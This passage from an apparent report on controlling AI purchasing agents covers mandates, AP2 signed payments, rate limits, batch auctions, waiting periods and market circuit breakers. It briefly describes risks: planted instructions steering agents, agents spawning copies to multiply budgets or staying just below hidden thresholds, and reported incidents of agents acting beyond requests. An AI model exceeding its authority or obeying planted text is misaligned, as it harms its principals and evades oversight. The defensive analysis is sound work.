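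| Expiry | Until further notice | Order date is no later than 31 December 2026 |

An order goes out only if it passes every check. The software blocks anything the mandate does not cover, or escalates it to a person. To write the mandate, the firm must also settle questions its buyers used to settle themselves, such as whether the £500 includes tax.

The manufacturer that overpaid on forty orders had limited the size of each order but not the price. The first order was 20 per cent above the market price, so the price check in the table would have stopped it if the manufacturer had paid the market price on its previous order.

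### Capping the total

If the mandate contained only the £500 order limit, the agent could place 100 orders of £450. Each would pass, but together they would commit the firm to £45,000.

With the £5,000 monthly budget, the first 11 orders pass, for a total of £4,950. The twelfth would bring the total to £5,400, so the software stops it. The firm cannot commit more than £5,000 that month, however fast the agent works and however long the managers take to notice a problem. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe the general danger that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody considered or approved.

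A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on a single order, because the software has to keep track of earlier orders. If it counts orders only when the invoices arrive 30 days later, an agent can place 100 orders before the first one counts towards the total. Two agents that share a budget can also check it at the same moment. If £500 is left and each agent places a £450 order, both orders pass and the firm overspends by £400. The software can prevent this by reserving the money before it approves an order.

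Copying limits to new agents causes a similar problem. If an agent with a £5,000 budget creates ten others and gives each the same budget, none of them has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend £50,000. The budget therefore has to cover the whole group.

The order limit is still useful because, with only a total cap, the agent could spend the entire £5,000 on one mistake. A cap can also be too low. If monthly spending is normally distributed with a mean of £4,000 and a standard deviation of £500, a £5,000 cap will interrupt ordinary purchasing about one month in 44.

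### The market access rule

Financial regulators have required limits like these for over a decade. Some US brokers used to let customers trade electronically under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. JD Supra describes this as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. A customer's faulty program could leave the broker responsible for trades it could not afford.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which ended the practice and also covers brokers' own trading. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if the order:

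- would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, either for that customer or for the broker as a whole
- exceeds limits on price or size, whether by itself or together with other orders over a short period
- appears to duplicate another order
- involves a security that the customer may not trade
- comes from a person or account that the broker has not approved.

Surveillance staff must also receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule contains no figures, so each broker must decide what limits suit its business. The rule also requires the broker to keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. A firm should likewise make sure that an agent cannot edit its own mandate.

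The checks take time. *Land of Sponsored Access*, published by Global Trading when brokers still offered unfiltered access, gives typical delays of 250 to 350 microseconds without checks and 550 to 750 with them. Some trading strategies depend on such differences of less than a thousandth of a second. Markets Media quoted Adam Afshar, the head of a trading firm, warning of a two-tier market in which brokers would trade faster than their customers.

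The rule's final provision took effect in November 2011. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the added delay drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market, but that trading became cheaper for other traders. To see why, suppose a dealer offers a share at £10.00 just as news makes it worth £10.05. A trader who reacts first buys at the old price, and the dealer loses 5p. If this happens in one trade in ten, the dealer must charge an average of 0.5p more per share to cover the loss. When the fastest traders slow down, dealers have more time to update their offers and can charge less. The paper found that the investors who traded with these dealers received the entire benefit.

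There is less evidence on whether the rule prevents accidents. Knight Capital lost $460 million nine months after the final provision took effect, and it had a limit that it had not connected to the router. The case shows that a firm can fail to comply, but it is little help in estimating how many faulty orders other brokers have blocked, because those orders caused no losses to report.

The SEC (2026) has since proposed amending the market access rule. The change is probably minor, because the rule refers to another trading rule, Rule 611, and the proposal's contents list in the Federal Register centres on abolishing Rule 611 and making matching changes elsewhere.

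### Signed mandates for agent payments

A broker knows its customers and can set their limits, but an online shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent cannot tell what the agent's principal has authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to solve this problem. Under AP2, the principal digitally signs a mandate stating what the agent may do. Others can then use the signature to check who authorised the mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

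AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its principal is away:

1. The agent turns the principal's request into an "open" mandate, which contains limits but no particular purchase.
2. A trusted screen displays the limits and the principal signs them. Ordinary code runs this screen, so a language model cannot misrepresent what the person is signing.
3. The agent finds a suitable product, and the merchant signs a description of the basket and its price.
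4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket and presents it with the open one.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the principal's limits, and the provider of the card or wallet checks the payment. Either can reject the purchase.

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a customer authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from one merchant, for up to $200, within the next hour. The agent buys them for $199. If a planted instruction had caused it to choose another pair or pay $250, the purchase would have failed the protocol's checks. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

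A mandate can also allow repeated purchases within a total budget. Whoever enforces the budget has to keep a running total, because a single payment doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. FARIGate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for a small vendor's checking system, explains that the system records AP2 budgets but won't enforce them until a later version. A customer who relied on such a system alone would be protected against one payment of £501 but not against 100 payments of £450. Larger payment companies may well be further ahead.

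Version 0.2 does not cover how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another or how to settle disputes, although the signed records can serve as evidence. A valid signature proves only that the principal agreed to the limits, not that the limits were sensible.

By late 2026 AP2 was one of several unfinished standards. Google has passed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, for further development. The Alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that companies have real deployments but hesitate whenever the stakes are high. He sees the industry moving towards open, shared standards, and lists AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework among the contributions to them. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, is working on a service to record and retrieve what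 a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on an effort to make different protocols work together. PayPal explains that trust in AP2, one of these protocols, depends partly on curated lists of approved participants for now, so an unknown merchant cannot join without approval.

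People are already using agents to shop before the standards are ready. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. Consumers in general are warier of letting agents pay. PYMNTS found that 56 per cent would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise payments.

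### Checking written rules automatically

Many company rules contain words such as "urgent" or "similar", which a language model can interpret but ordinary code cannot easily apply. In *Think Before You Act*, the supermarket agents consult written rules before each important action, then proceed, correct the action or escalate it. One rule permits contact only with verified suppliers, "because unverified suppliers introduce supply chain and compliance risk". The rules include reasons because research on human compliance suggests that people follow rules more consistently when they understand them.

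The researchers tested four situations ten times each, with varied wording. The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and checking the rules added an average of 0.65 seconds. The ordering agent that places 1,200 orders an hour would spend 13 minutes of every hour on these checks.

One of the two errors involved the $45,000 order. It was well over the $10,000 threshold, so the agent should have escalated it in all ten runs, but did so in only nine. *Think Before You Act* reports an escalation precision of 100 per cent because all 19 escalations were justified, but precision does not count orders that the agent should have escalated and didn't. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the error rate, since one miss in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

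A line of code comparing $45,000 with $10,000 would have been right every time. *Think Before You Act* also describes AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks agents' actions against formal rules outside the model. AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

The argument for using a language model is that it can apply a rule's purpose to cases the rule's writer did not foresee. The test supports this only weakly, because its unforeseen case was a misleading request to contact an unverified supplier, which the written rule already forbade. The model was still useful because it usually found a verified supplier to use instead of just stopping.

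The same agent also proposes and checks the action, so a planted instruction could mislead it at both steps. The researchers acknowledge that they built no dedicated protection against this and recommend adding deterministic checks where a firm needs certainty. A firm could sensibly check amounts, dates and lists in code and use a model only for terms that need interpretation.

*Governing at Machine Speed* proposes a more ambitious system with five layers. They would find the AI systems in use, score the risk of each interaction, enforce the rules, keep tamper-evident records and suggest changes to the rules. The enforcement layer could permit, modify, refuse or escalate an action. The whole check is meant to take less than 100 milliseconds.

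Nobody has built even a prototype of the system proposed in *Governing at Machine Speed*. The proposal relies on established technology, such as software that filters web traffic, but the only evidence for the combined system is a set of estimates of how it would have handled three past incidents. In one, an agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, and engineers ended up with access to systems they had no permission to use. By the paper's estimate, the system would have stopped the post in under a second.

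| Check | Time per action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's checks on an order | roughly 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds | Difference between Global Trading's ranges |
| *Governing at Machine Speed* | under 100 milliseconds | Target for an unbuilt system |
| *Think Before You Act* | 650 milliseconds | Average of 40 test runs |
| One human reviewer with 16 cases an hour | 15 minutes | Calculation from the previous section, including the wait |

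The 100-millisecond target looks realistic for comparing an amount with a limit, but less realistic for the proposed system's harder tasks, such as checking a model's statements against a knowledge base.

### When a rule misses its purpose

All these systems apply the rule as written, which may differ from what its author wanted. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a maintenance service for £450 a month with a minimum term of three years. If the software checks only the first payment, the contract falls within the £500 limit but commits the firm to £16,200. A human buyer would have realised that the limit was meant for single purchases.

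The price check in the mandate allows each price to be up to 10 per cent above the last one, so a vendor that raises its price by 10 per cent every time can more than double it in eight orders. Comparing each price with a fixed contract price would prevent this.

A rule can also block an action that the people who set it would have wanted. If a pump fails on a Friday evening and the replacement costs £520, the order limit stops the agent from buying it, even if the idle production line costs the company £2,000 an hour.

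Rules that once worked go out of date too. A part that cost £480 when the managers chose the £500 limit costs £504 after a 5 per cent price rise, so every order for it then needs approval. If its price falls, the agent can order more of it without approval than the managers intended.

One remedy is to make an agent's authority expire quickly. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still allows the agent to finish its task. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour granting access for a single task and withdrawing it automatically when the task is complete. Both approaches suit a one-off purchase, such as a pair of trainers, better than year-round purchasing, where somebody has to keep renewing the mandate. If a firm has 200 mandates and a proper review of each takes 15 minutes, annual renewal takes 50 hours a year and monthly renewal takes 600. Monthly renewal would cut the average time an outdated rule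 stays in force from six months to about two weeks, but only if reviewers continue to read each mandate before renewing it.

Scheduled revision is less demanding. The market access rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year and the chief executive to certify them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that this certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. A year is probably too long for agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that frameworks for governing them start to go out of date before practitioners adopt them. A firm could also revise a rule when its results change. For example, if the share of orders that fail the price check jumps from 2 to 10 per cent, either prices have risen or the agent has started to behave differently.

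Managers can write some of the revisions in advance. In *Think Before You Act*, a signal that a supplier has been disrupted activates a stricter rule that requires a person to review every change of supplier. The agent escalated the change in all ten test runs, although the replacement was a verified supplier that it could normally have used. This works only for emergencies that the managers thought of and the software can recognise.

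For everything else, the agent can escalate unfamiliar cases, within the limits on reviewers' capacity described earlier. Software can easily recognise a supplier's first order, a new item code or a price outside the past year's range. AP2 similarly lets a merchant bring the customer back to confirm if the merchant is unsure it can meet a request. But some failures can occur even when every order looks familiar. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If agents at 50 firms respond to a shortage by each spending their full £5,000 on the same part, every order is within its mandate, but suppliers face £250,000 of demand at once.

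Recognising an unfamiliar case also depends on what the software records. If it stores only the item, supplier and price, the three-year maintenance contract looks like any other £450 purchase. The firm could refuse every contract with a term that the mandate does not mention. That would stop the maintenance contract, but also many harmless orders whose suppliers had added a clause about returns.

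## Rate limits, batching and waiting periods

A mandate stops only the faults that people foresaw when they wrote it. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time, whatever the agent is doing, so it also limits the damage from unforeseen faults. The £5,000 monthly budget described earlier has a similar effect, but the agent could spend it all in the first minute of the month.

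### The token bucket

The token bucket is an algorithm that limits both sudden bursts and the average rate over a longer period. Engineers have long used it to control traffic on computer networks. It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full of tokens.
2. The software adds tokens at a steady rate, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. Each action uses one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the next action waits for a token, or the software refuses it.

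If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens a minute, an agent can take at most B + rT actions in T minutes. A bucket of 50 refilled at 10 a minute therefore allows a burst of 50, and at most 50 + 10 × 95 = 1,000 actions in 95 minutes.

The faulty ordering agent from earlier examples placed 1,900 orders in 95 minutes, or 20 a minute. With this bucket, it would use 20 tokens a minute and gain 10, so the bucket would be empty after five minutes and 100 orders. The agent could then place only 10 orders a minute, for a total of 1,000 over the 95 minutes. With 5 per cent of orders wrong at £200 each, the loss would be £10,000 instead of £19,000.

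A simpler limit of 600 orders an hour has the same average rate, but if the count restarts on the hour, the agent can place 600 orders just before ten o'clock and another 600 just after.

A firm can also use the formula to choose its bucket size and refill rate. If a planted instruction made every order wrong, 1,000 orders would cost £200,000. A firm that can afford to lose only £20,000 in 95 minutes has to keep B + 95r at or below 100, for example with a bucket of five refilled at one a minute.

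Making the excess orders wait has an advantage over refusing them. After 95 minutes, 900 orders would still be waiting, and the firm could cancel them before any supplier had seen them. If the software refuses them, the agent may keep resubmitting them, so the software should make the agent wait longer after each refusal.

### What the limit should count

Under a limit on the number of requests, looking up a price counts the same as signing a contract. An agent running short of requests could therefore save some by combining ten small orders into one large one, or by no longer checking its suppliers.

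Tokens can stand for money instead. Suppose a bucket holds £1,000 and gains £200 an hour. Two orders of £450 can go out immediately, but a third has to wait an hour and 45 minutes. The software should count everything an order commits the firm to, so the three-year maintenance contract at £450 a month would use £16,200. That is more than the bucket can hold, so a person would have to approve it. A binding offer to a supplier should also use tokens, which go back into the bucket if the supplier declines.

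The recipient has a different reason to set a limit. A request for a quote doesn't commit the buyer to anything but takes a supplier half an hour to answer, so the supplier needs to count requests. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's rate of actions, its total use of resources and how often it uses each tool, but warn that the right thresholds are hard to determine.

### Agents, principals and whole markets

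A limit on each agent fails when a principal can run more agents. The table assumes that every firm runs 20 agents and uses its full allowance.

| Limit | Actions a minute by one firm | Actions a minute by 50 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute for each agent | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10 a minute for each principal | 10 | 500 |
| 300 a minute for the whole market | up to 300 | 300 |

In some places, it is already common for one principal to run many agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents per principal, so a limit of 10 actions a minute per agent would allow the average principal 880 actions a minute.

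A limit on each principal solves this only if somebody can tell which agents belong to whom. Otherwise one principal can pose as many (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent's identity to a verified principal. Even then, 50 firms within their own limits may overwhelm a supplier that can handle 300 requests a minute. A limit on the whole market prevents that, but one firm could use the entire allowance and leave none for the other 49, so each firm also needs a guaranteed share.

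An agent that knows a limit can stay just below it. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to hide the exact thresholds that trigger emergency slowdowns. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that participants must be able to anticipate and understand a market's rules. A marketplace could meet both aims by publishing the everyday allowance, which firms need for planning, and hiding only the emergency thresholds.

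### Frequent batch auctions

A rate limit does not stop agents from racing. If the first acceptable offer wins, an agent that may send only one offer a minute still gains by sending it a millisecond before its competitor does. Stock markets have had this problem for years. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute it to the way exchanges process orders.

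Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time, in the order they arrive. In the earlier example, a dealer lost 5p because a faster trader bought its share at £10.00 just as news made it worth £10.05. The dealer can lose even if nobody is faster. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the news at the same moment, and the dealer tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. The exchange has to process one of the ten messages first, so the dealer has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time.

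Each firm can improve its chances by getting faster, but if all ten do so, the odds stay the same and they have all spent money on faster equipment. Budish and colleagues regard this spending as a waste that competition will not remove.

They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous. All trades then take place at the one price where supply meets demand.

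This weakens the reward for speed in two ways. In a continuous market, a firm that is 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the dealer always wins the race. With auctions every tenth of a second, it gets ahead only if the news arrives in a particular 100-microsecond window just before an auction, which happens one time in 1,000. And if several firms reach the old offer before the dealer can cancel it, they have to outbid one another. This raises the price to nearly £10.05, so the dealer loses almost nothing.

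In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim write that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. They expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, because dealers would be willing to buy and sell more.

According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices go out of date if the batch interval is too long, and some racing survives if it is too short. The total cost is therefore lowest somewhere in between. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić point out in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (2026) that batching also gives up some of the smooth price adjustment of continuous trading.

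Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Chen and colleagues note that on Euronext Amsterdam, the continuous market's share of investors' trading in large companies fell from 65 per cent to under 45 per cent between 2020 and 2025, as trading moved to the auction at the end of the day. They take this as a sign that investors prefer auctions, but part of the move may be due to index funds, whose managers often want the closing price.

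### How much the races cost

Ordinary market data do not show who lost a race, because a failed order leaves no trace in them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages for 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They looked for moments when several traders went after the same price at almost the same time and some of them failed. For the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, they found:

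| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races in an average share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |

The six most active firms won 82 per cent of the races. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but won because of small random differences in processing time.

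Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other trading about 0.005 per cent, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. The total trading cost is about £3, so removing the races would cut that total by 17 per cent. They estimate the sums at stake in share trading worldwide at around $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion).

The evidence for the races is strong because the researchers observed them directly. The 17 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on a new design eliminating the races and on dealers passing on the whole saving. The worldwide figure is also extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one country.

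### The IEX delay

IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by passing them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. Bollerman, in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*, explains that the delay protects clients' orders from traders who have already seen a new price on another exchange. Bollerman co-founded IEX and was arguing for its approval as an exchange.

IEX delays every trader's message equally, so the delay does not change whose message arrives first. It protects orders that follow the market price, because IEX receives other exchanges' prices without the delay and can update those orders before a faster trader reaches them. It does not protect a dealer who has to send a cancellation through the same delay.

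When the SEC (2016) approved IEX as an exchange, it also required other trading venues to honour prices subject to a small delay. IEX then introduced exchange trading in stages, alphabetically by share symbol, so Hu (2018) could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*. On average, trading costs and dealers' losses to better-informed traders fell. The effect on how well prices reflected new information was mixed.

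Hu's result fits the theory, but the delay began when IEX became an exchange, and Hu finds plausible evidence that the new status contributed to the changes, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the 350-microsecond delay. The effect of a delay also depends on which orders it applies to. On a Canadian exchange, a delay that some dealers' orders could skip increased fast dealers' profits at the expense of other dealers and the market as a whole.

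### Offer windows for agents

A marketplace for agents can apply the same principle over a longer interval by collecting offers until a deadline and then giving them all to the buyer's agent together. In the earlier example, the supplier that needed a manager's approval to offer £9,000 would win the sale. Waiting until the deadline removes the advantage of replying first, which matters because the agents that Bansal and colleagues tested usually accepted the first offer.

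Some models also favour an offer because of its position in a list. *Advertising to Agents* recommends putting the options in random order. The agent may still favour the top of the list, but every seller has the same chance of being listed first. Marketplaces should also keep offers sealed until the deadline, so that a fast agent can't wait to see the others and undercut them by a penny.

Sellers may try to get round the window with offers that expire after ten minutes. The marketplace can require offers to stay open until the deadline, but then a seller whose costs rise is in the same position as the dealer with the old price. It can avoid this problem by letting sellers revise or withdraw sealed offers until the deadline, because the buyer cannot accept an offer before then.

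Feeding America, a US network of food banks, already uses sealed bids to allocate donated food. Chen and colleagues cite its daily rounds as a way to let food banks compete with larger ones even if they have no staff to watch auctions all day. These bidders are people, but they face the same difficulty as a supplier whose manager is in meetings until the afternoon.

The evidence for AI agents is more limited. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively? (2026)*, four merchants' agents make simultaneous offers in each round without seeing one another's, and the customer takes the best. This shows that agents can work with an offer window, but the benchmark doesn't compare the window with a first-come rule.

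Chen and colleagues compared batch and continuous trading in a simulated market for contracts on whether datasets would be released. Some traders used strong or weak agents, and others were slow. In 40 simulated worlds with simple programmed traders, batching moved prices closer to the best estimate the evidence allowed. It also turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into an average profit of 9.2. When the market contained only agents, batch and continuous trading gave the same results.

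Claude models then read the news and estimated the probabilities in six worlds. Batching improved the market's overall score in all six, but it no longer protected the slow traders. Six worlds is a small sample, and trading contracts differs from choosing a supplier. Still, the result is a reason to test an offer window with the agents that will use it, and to measure what slow participants gain separately from how well the market works overall.

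### Waiting periods before a deal is final

Unlike an offer window, which delays the choice itself, a waiting period delays when the choice becomes binding. Suppose every order from the faulty agent becomes final after an hour, and the firm halts the agent after 95 minutes, as before. By then, only the orders from the first 35 minutes are final, including 35 wrong ones that cost £7,000. The firm can still cancel the other 60 wrong orders, saving £12,000 without slowing the agent's work. A waiting period of 95 minutes would have avoided the whole loss.

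Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. A cooling-off period would let the company withdraw. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a structured form before they commit, so that a person has something short to check during the wait.

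A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. Anthropic reportedly took more than two months to discover the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, so holding the tip for a day would probably have changed nothing.

Buyers can also abuse free cancellation. A buyer's agent could order the same parts from ten suppliers and cancel nine just before the orders became final. The suppliers would have reserved ten batches to make one sale, and they would raise their prices to cover the cost. A marketplace can discourage this by charging a cancellation fee or limiting how many orders each principal may cancel.

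Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays for another reason. If thousands of shopping agents switch to a cheaper seller at once, a delay gives sellers and regulators time to respond before the switching causes more switching. But a delay can also make feedback worse. An agent that ignores its pending orders will order too much, like the warehouse agent described earlier, whose stock record was out of date.

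### The cost of slowing down

A firm that slows down alone can lose business to its competitors. Suppose two suppliers share 100 sales a day, each worth £100 in profit. If a supplier quotes immediately, errors cost it an average of £20 a sale. An hour of checking removes the errors, but a buyer's agent gives nine sales in ten to whichever supplier replies first. The first supplier's daily profit is:

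| | Competitor quotes immediately | Competitor checks for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier quotes immediately | £4,000 | £7,200 |
| First supplier checks for an hour | £1,000 | £5,000 |

Each supplier earns more by quoting immediately, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore earn £4,000, although they would earn £5,000 if both checked first. With an offer window of at least an hour, both earn £5,000, because neither can gain from replying sooner.

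Reid and colleagues make the same argument about shared resources. They conclude that the limit has to bind everyone, because a firm whose agents hold back soon loses out to firms whose agents do not. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

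The objection is weaker where speed brings little advantage. In the freight tournament described earlier, agents that met the deadline gained no visible benefit from being faster. The objection is also weaker for marketplaces. A trader who slows down alone loses races to faster traders, but an exchange that slows everyone, as IEX does, can attract investors who would otherwise lose those races. IEX was still expanding in 2025, when the SEC considered its proposal for an options market with a similar delay.

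Urgent work is harder to reconcile with a fixed wait. Suppose a buyer needs 100 units and receives one offer an hour, with prices spread evenly between £90 and £110 as in the earlier example. The expected total cost is the lowest price offered so far plus the cost of waiting:

| Hours waited | Delay costs £20 an hour | Delay costs £2,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,020 | £12,000 |
| 4 | £9,480 | £17,400 |
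| 9 | £9,380 | £27,200 |
| 24 | £9,560 | £57,080 |

The first buyer does best with a window of nine hours. The second, whose production line is idle, should take the first offer. Since no single window suits both, a marketplace could let each buyer set a deadline when it asks for offers. A firm that uses rate limits can keep a small separate bucket for emergencies, perhaps five orders a day. If a manager sees every emergency order afterwards, the agent can't treat routine orders as urgent without anyone noticing.

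A rate limit does not change the faulty agent's error rate, which is still 5 per cent with the bucket of 50, but slower work is easier to check. When the agent places 10 orders a minute instead of 20, the checker described earlier sees twice the share of them, which halves the expected loss before detection to £10,000. This benefit disappears if the firm responds to the lower volume by moving the checker to other work.

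### Who can impose each limit

In each of the three governance settings, someone different is able to impose these measures.

| Setting | Rate limit | Offer window | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The firm limits each agent and all its agents together | The firm tells its agent to wait before choosing | The firm holds orders before sending them |
| Federated governance | The marketplace limits each member and the total | The marketplace holds all offers until a deadline | The members' agreement delays finality |
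| Open environments | Each firm limits its own agents and what it accepts from others | A buyer announces its own deadline | The two sides agree on one, or the law requires it |

A firm has the most control over its own agents. It can cap how many run at once, which also limits an agent that keeps creating others. Once an order has left the firm, the firm can no longer add a waiting period on its own.

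A marketplace can bind all its members and usually knows who they are, so it is best placed to solve the problem of the two suppliers. According to Chen and colleagues, the first live marketplaces for agents already have rules on rate limits and failed deals. But if the operator earns a fee on every sale, a limit that reduces mistaken purchases also reduces its income.

In open environments, a website can limit requests per account, but a principal with 88 agents may be able to open 88 accounts. A buyer can announce that it will choose at five o'clock, but it cannot stop a seller from accepting another buyer's order at noon.

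## Stopping agents and reversing their actions

A rate limit only slows a faulty agent, whereas a circuit breaker is a rule that halts it automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Managers make the decision when they write the rule, so the agent doesn't keep placing orders while they deliberate. The ordering agent from earlier examples costs its firm £200 a minute and runs for 95 minutes before it is halted, and the firm spends 60 of those minutes deciding what to do. If a breaker had halted the agent after 30 minutes, when staff first noticed the fault, the firm would have lost £6,000 instead of £19,000.

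Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988 and have studied them closely, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### How US exchanges halt trading

The US market-wide breaker measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) gives three levels:

| Level | Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
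|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes how a halt works:

1. Before the market opens, a central data service calculates the three index values that would trigger a halt.
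2. From 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second.
3. If the index has fallen 7 per cent, the service sends out a breach message. The exchanges then send a halt message for every share they list, and options exchanges stop too.
4. After 15 minutes, each share's main exchange reopens it with an auction.
5. Other exchanges wait for the main exchange before they trade that share again.

Nobody has to approve the halt, but many people need to know about it. When a halt looked likely in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept it going until every share had resumed trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) depended on this call because it did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff halted futures trading by hand about a minute after each breach.

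Single shares have their own circuit breaker, the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which keeps each share's trades within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for others. If a large company's shares average $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. If they do neither, the main exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

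The 15-second wait prevents many unnecessary pauses. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 97,195 cases in which a price reached the edge of its band, but only 10,763 pauses.

A band that follows the recent average can miss a steady fall. If a share lost 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average would stay only a few per cent above its current price, so the share could fall 26 per cent in half an hour without reaching the 5 per cent limit. The market-wide breaker avoids this by comparing the index with a fixed value, the previous close. A firm that monitors an agent's prices likewise needs to compare them with a fixed value as well as a recent one.

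### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker halted trading four times as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Start of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On all four days, the exchanges promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 shares, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Quoted prices then became less volatile. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed and that prices became more informative.

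Both bodies represent exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts. Prices might have steadied anyway, and on each of the four days the index fell further after trading resumed.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether the market needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which Chen co-wrote, compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. According to MIT Sloan, the breaker generally lowered prices. The objection to pauses is strongest when prices are falling because of bad news, as in the pandemic, since a 15-minute halt does not change the news. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, buyers had temporarily disappeared, and a pause gave them time to return.

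Another concern is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. A committee advising the SEC raised this in 2016 and suggested a 10 per cent threshold instead of 7, citing evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached its 7 per cent limit. China dropped that breaker within days of introducing it.

The US data do not show the same rush. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent without reaching 7, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 per cent without reaching 13. The WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Four halts are a small sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. China's 7 per cent limit closed the market for the day, whereas the first US halt lasts 15 minutes, so a US trader loses less by waiting. If this explanation is right, a rush is most likely near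 the US 20 per cent level, which also closes the market for the day. This is untested because the market has never reached that level under the current rules.

### False alarms and late stops

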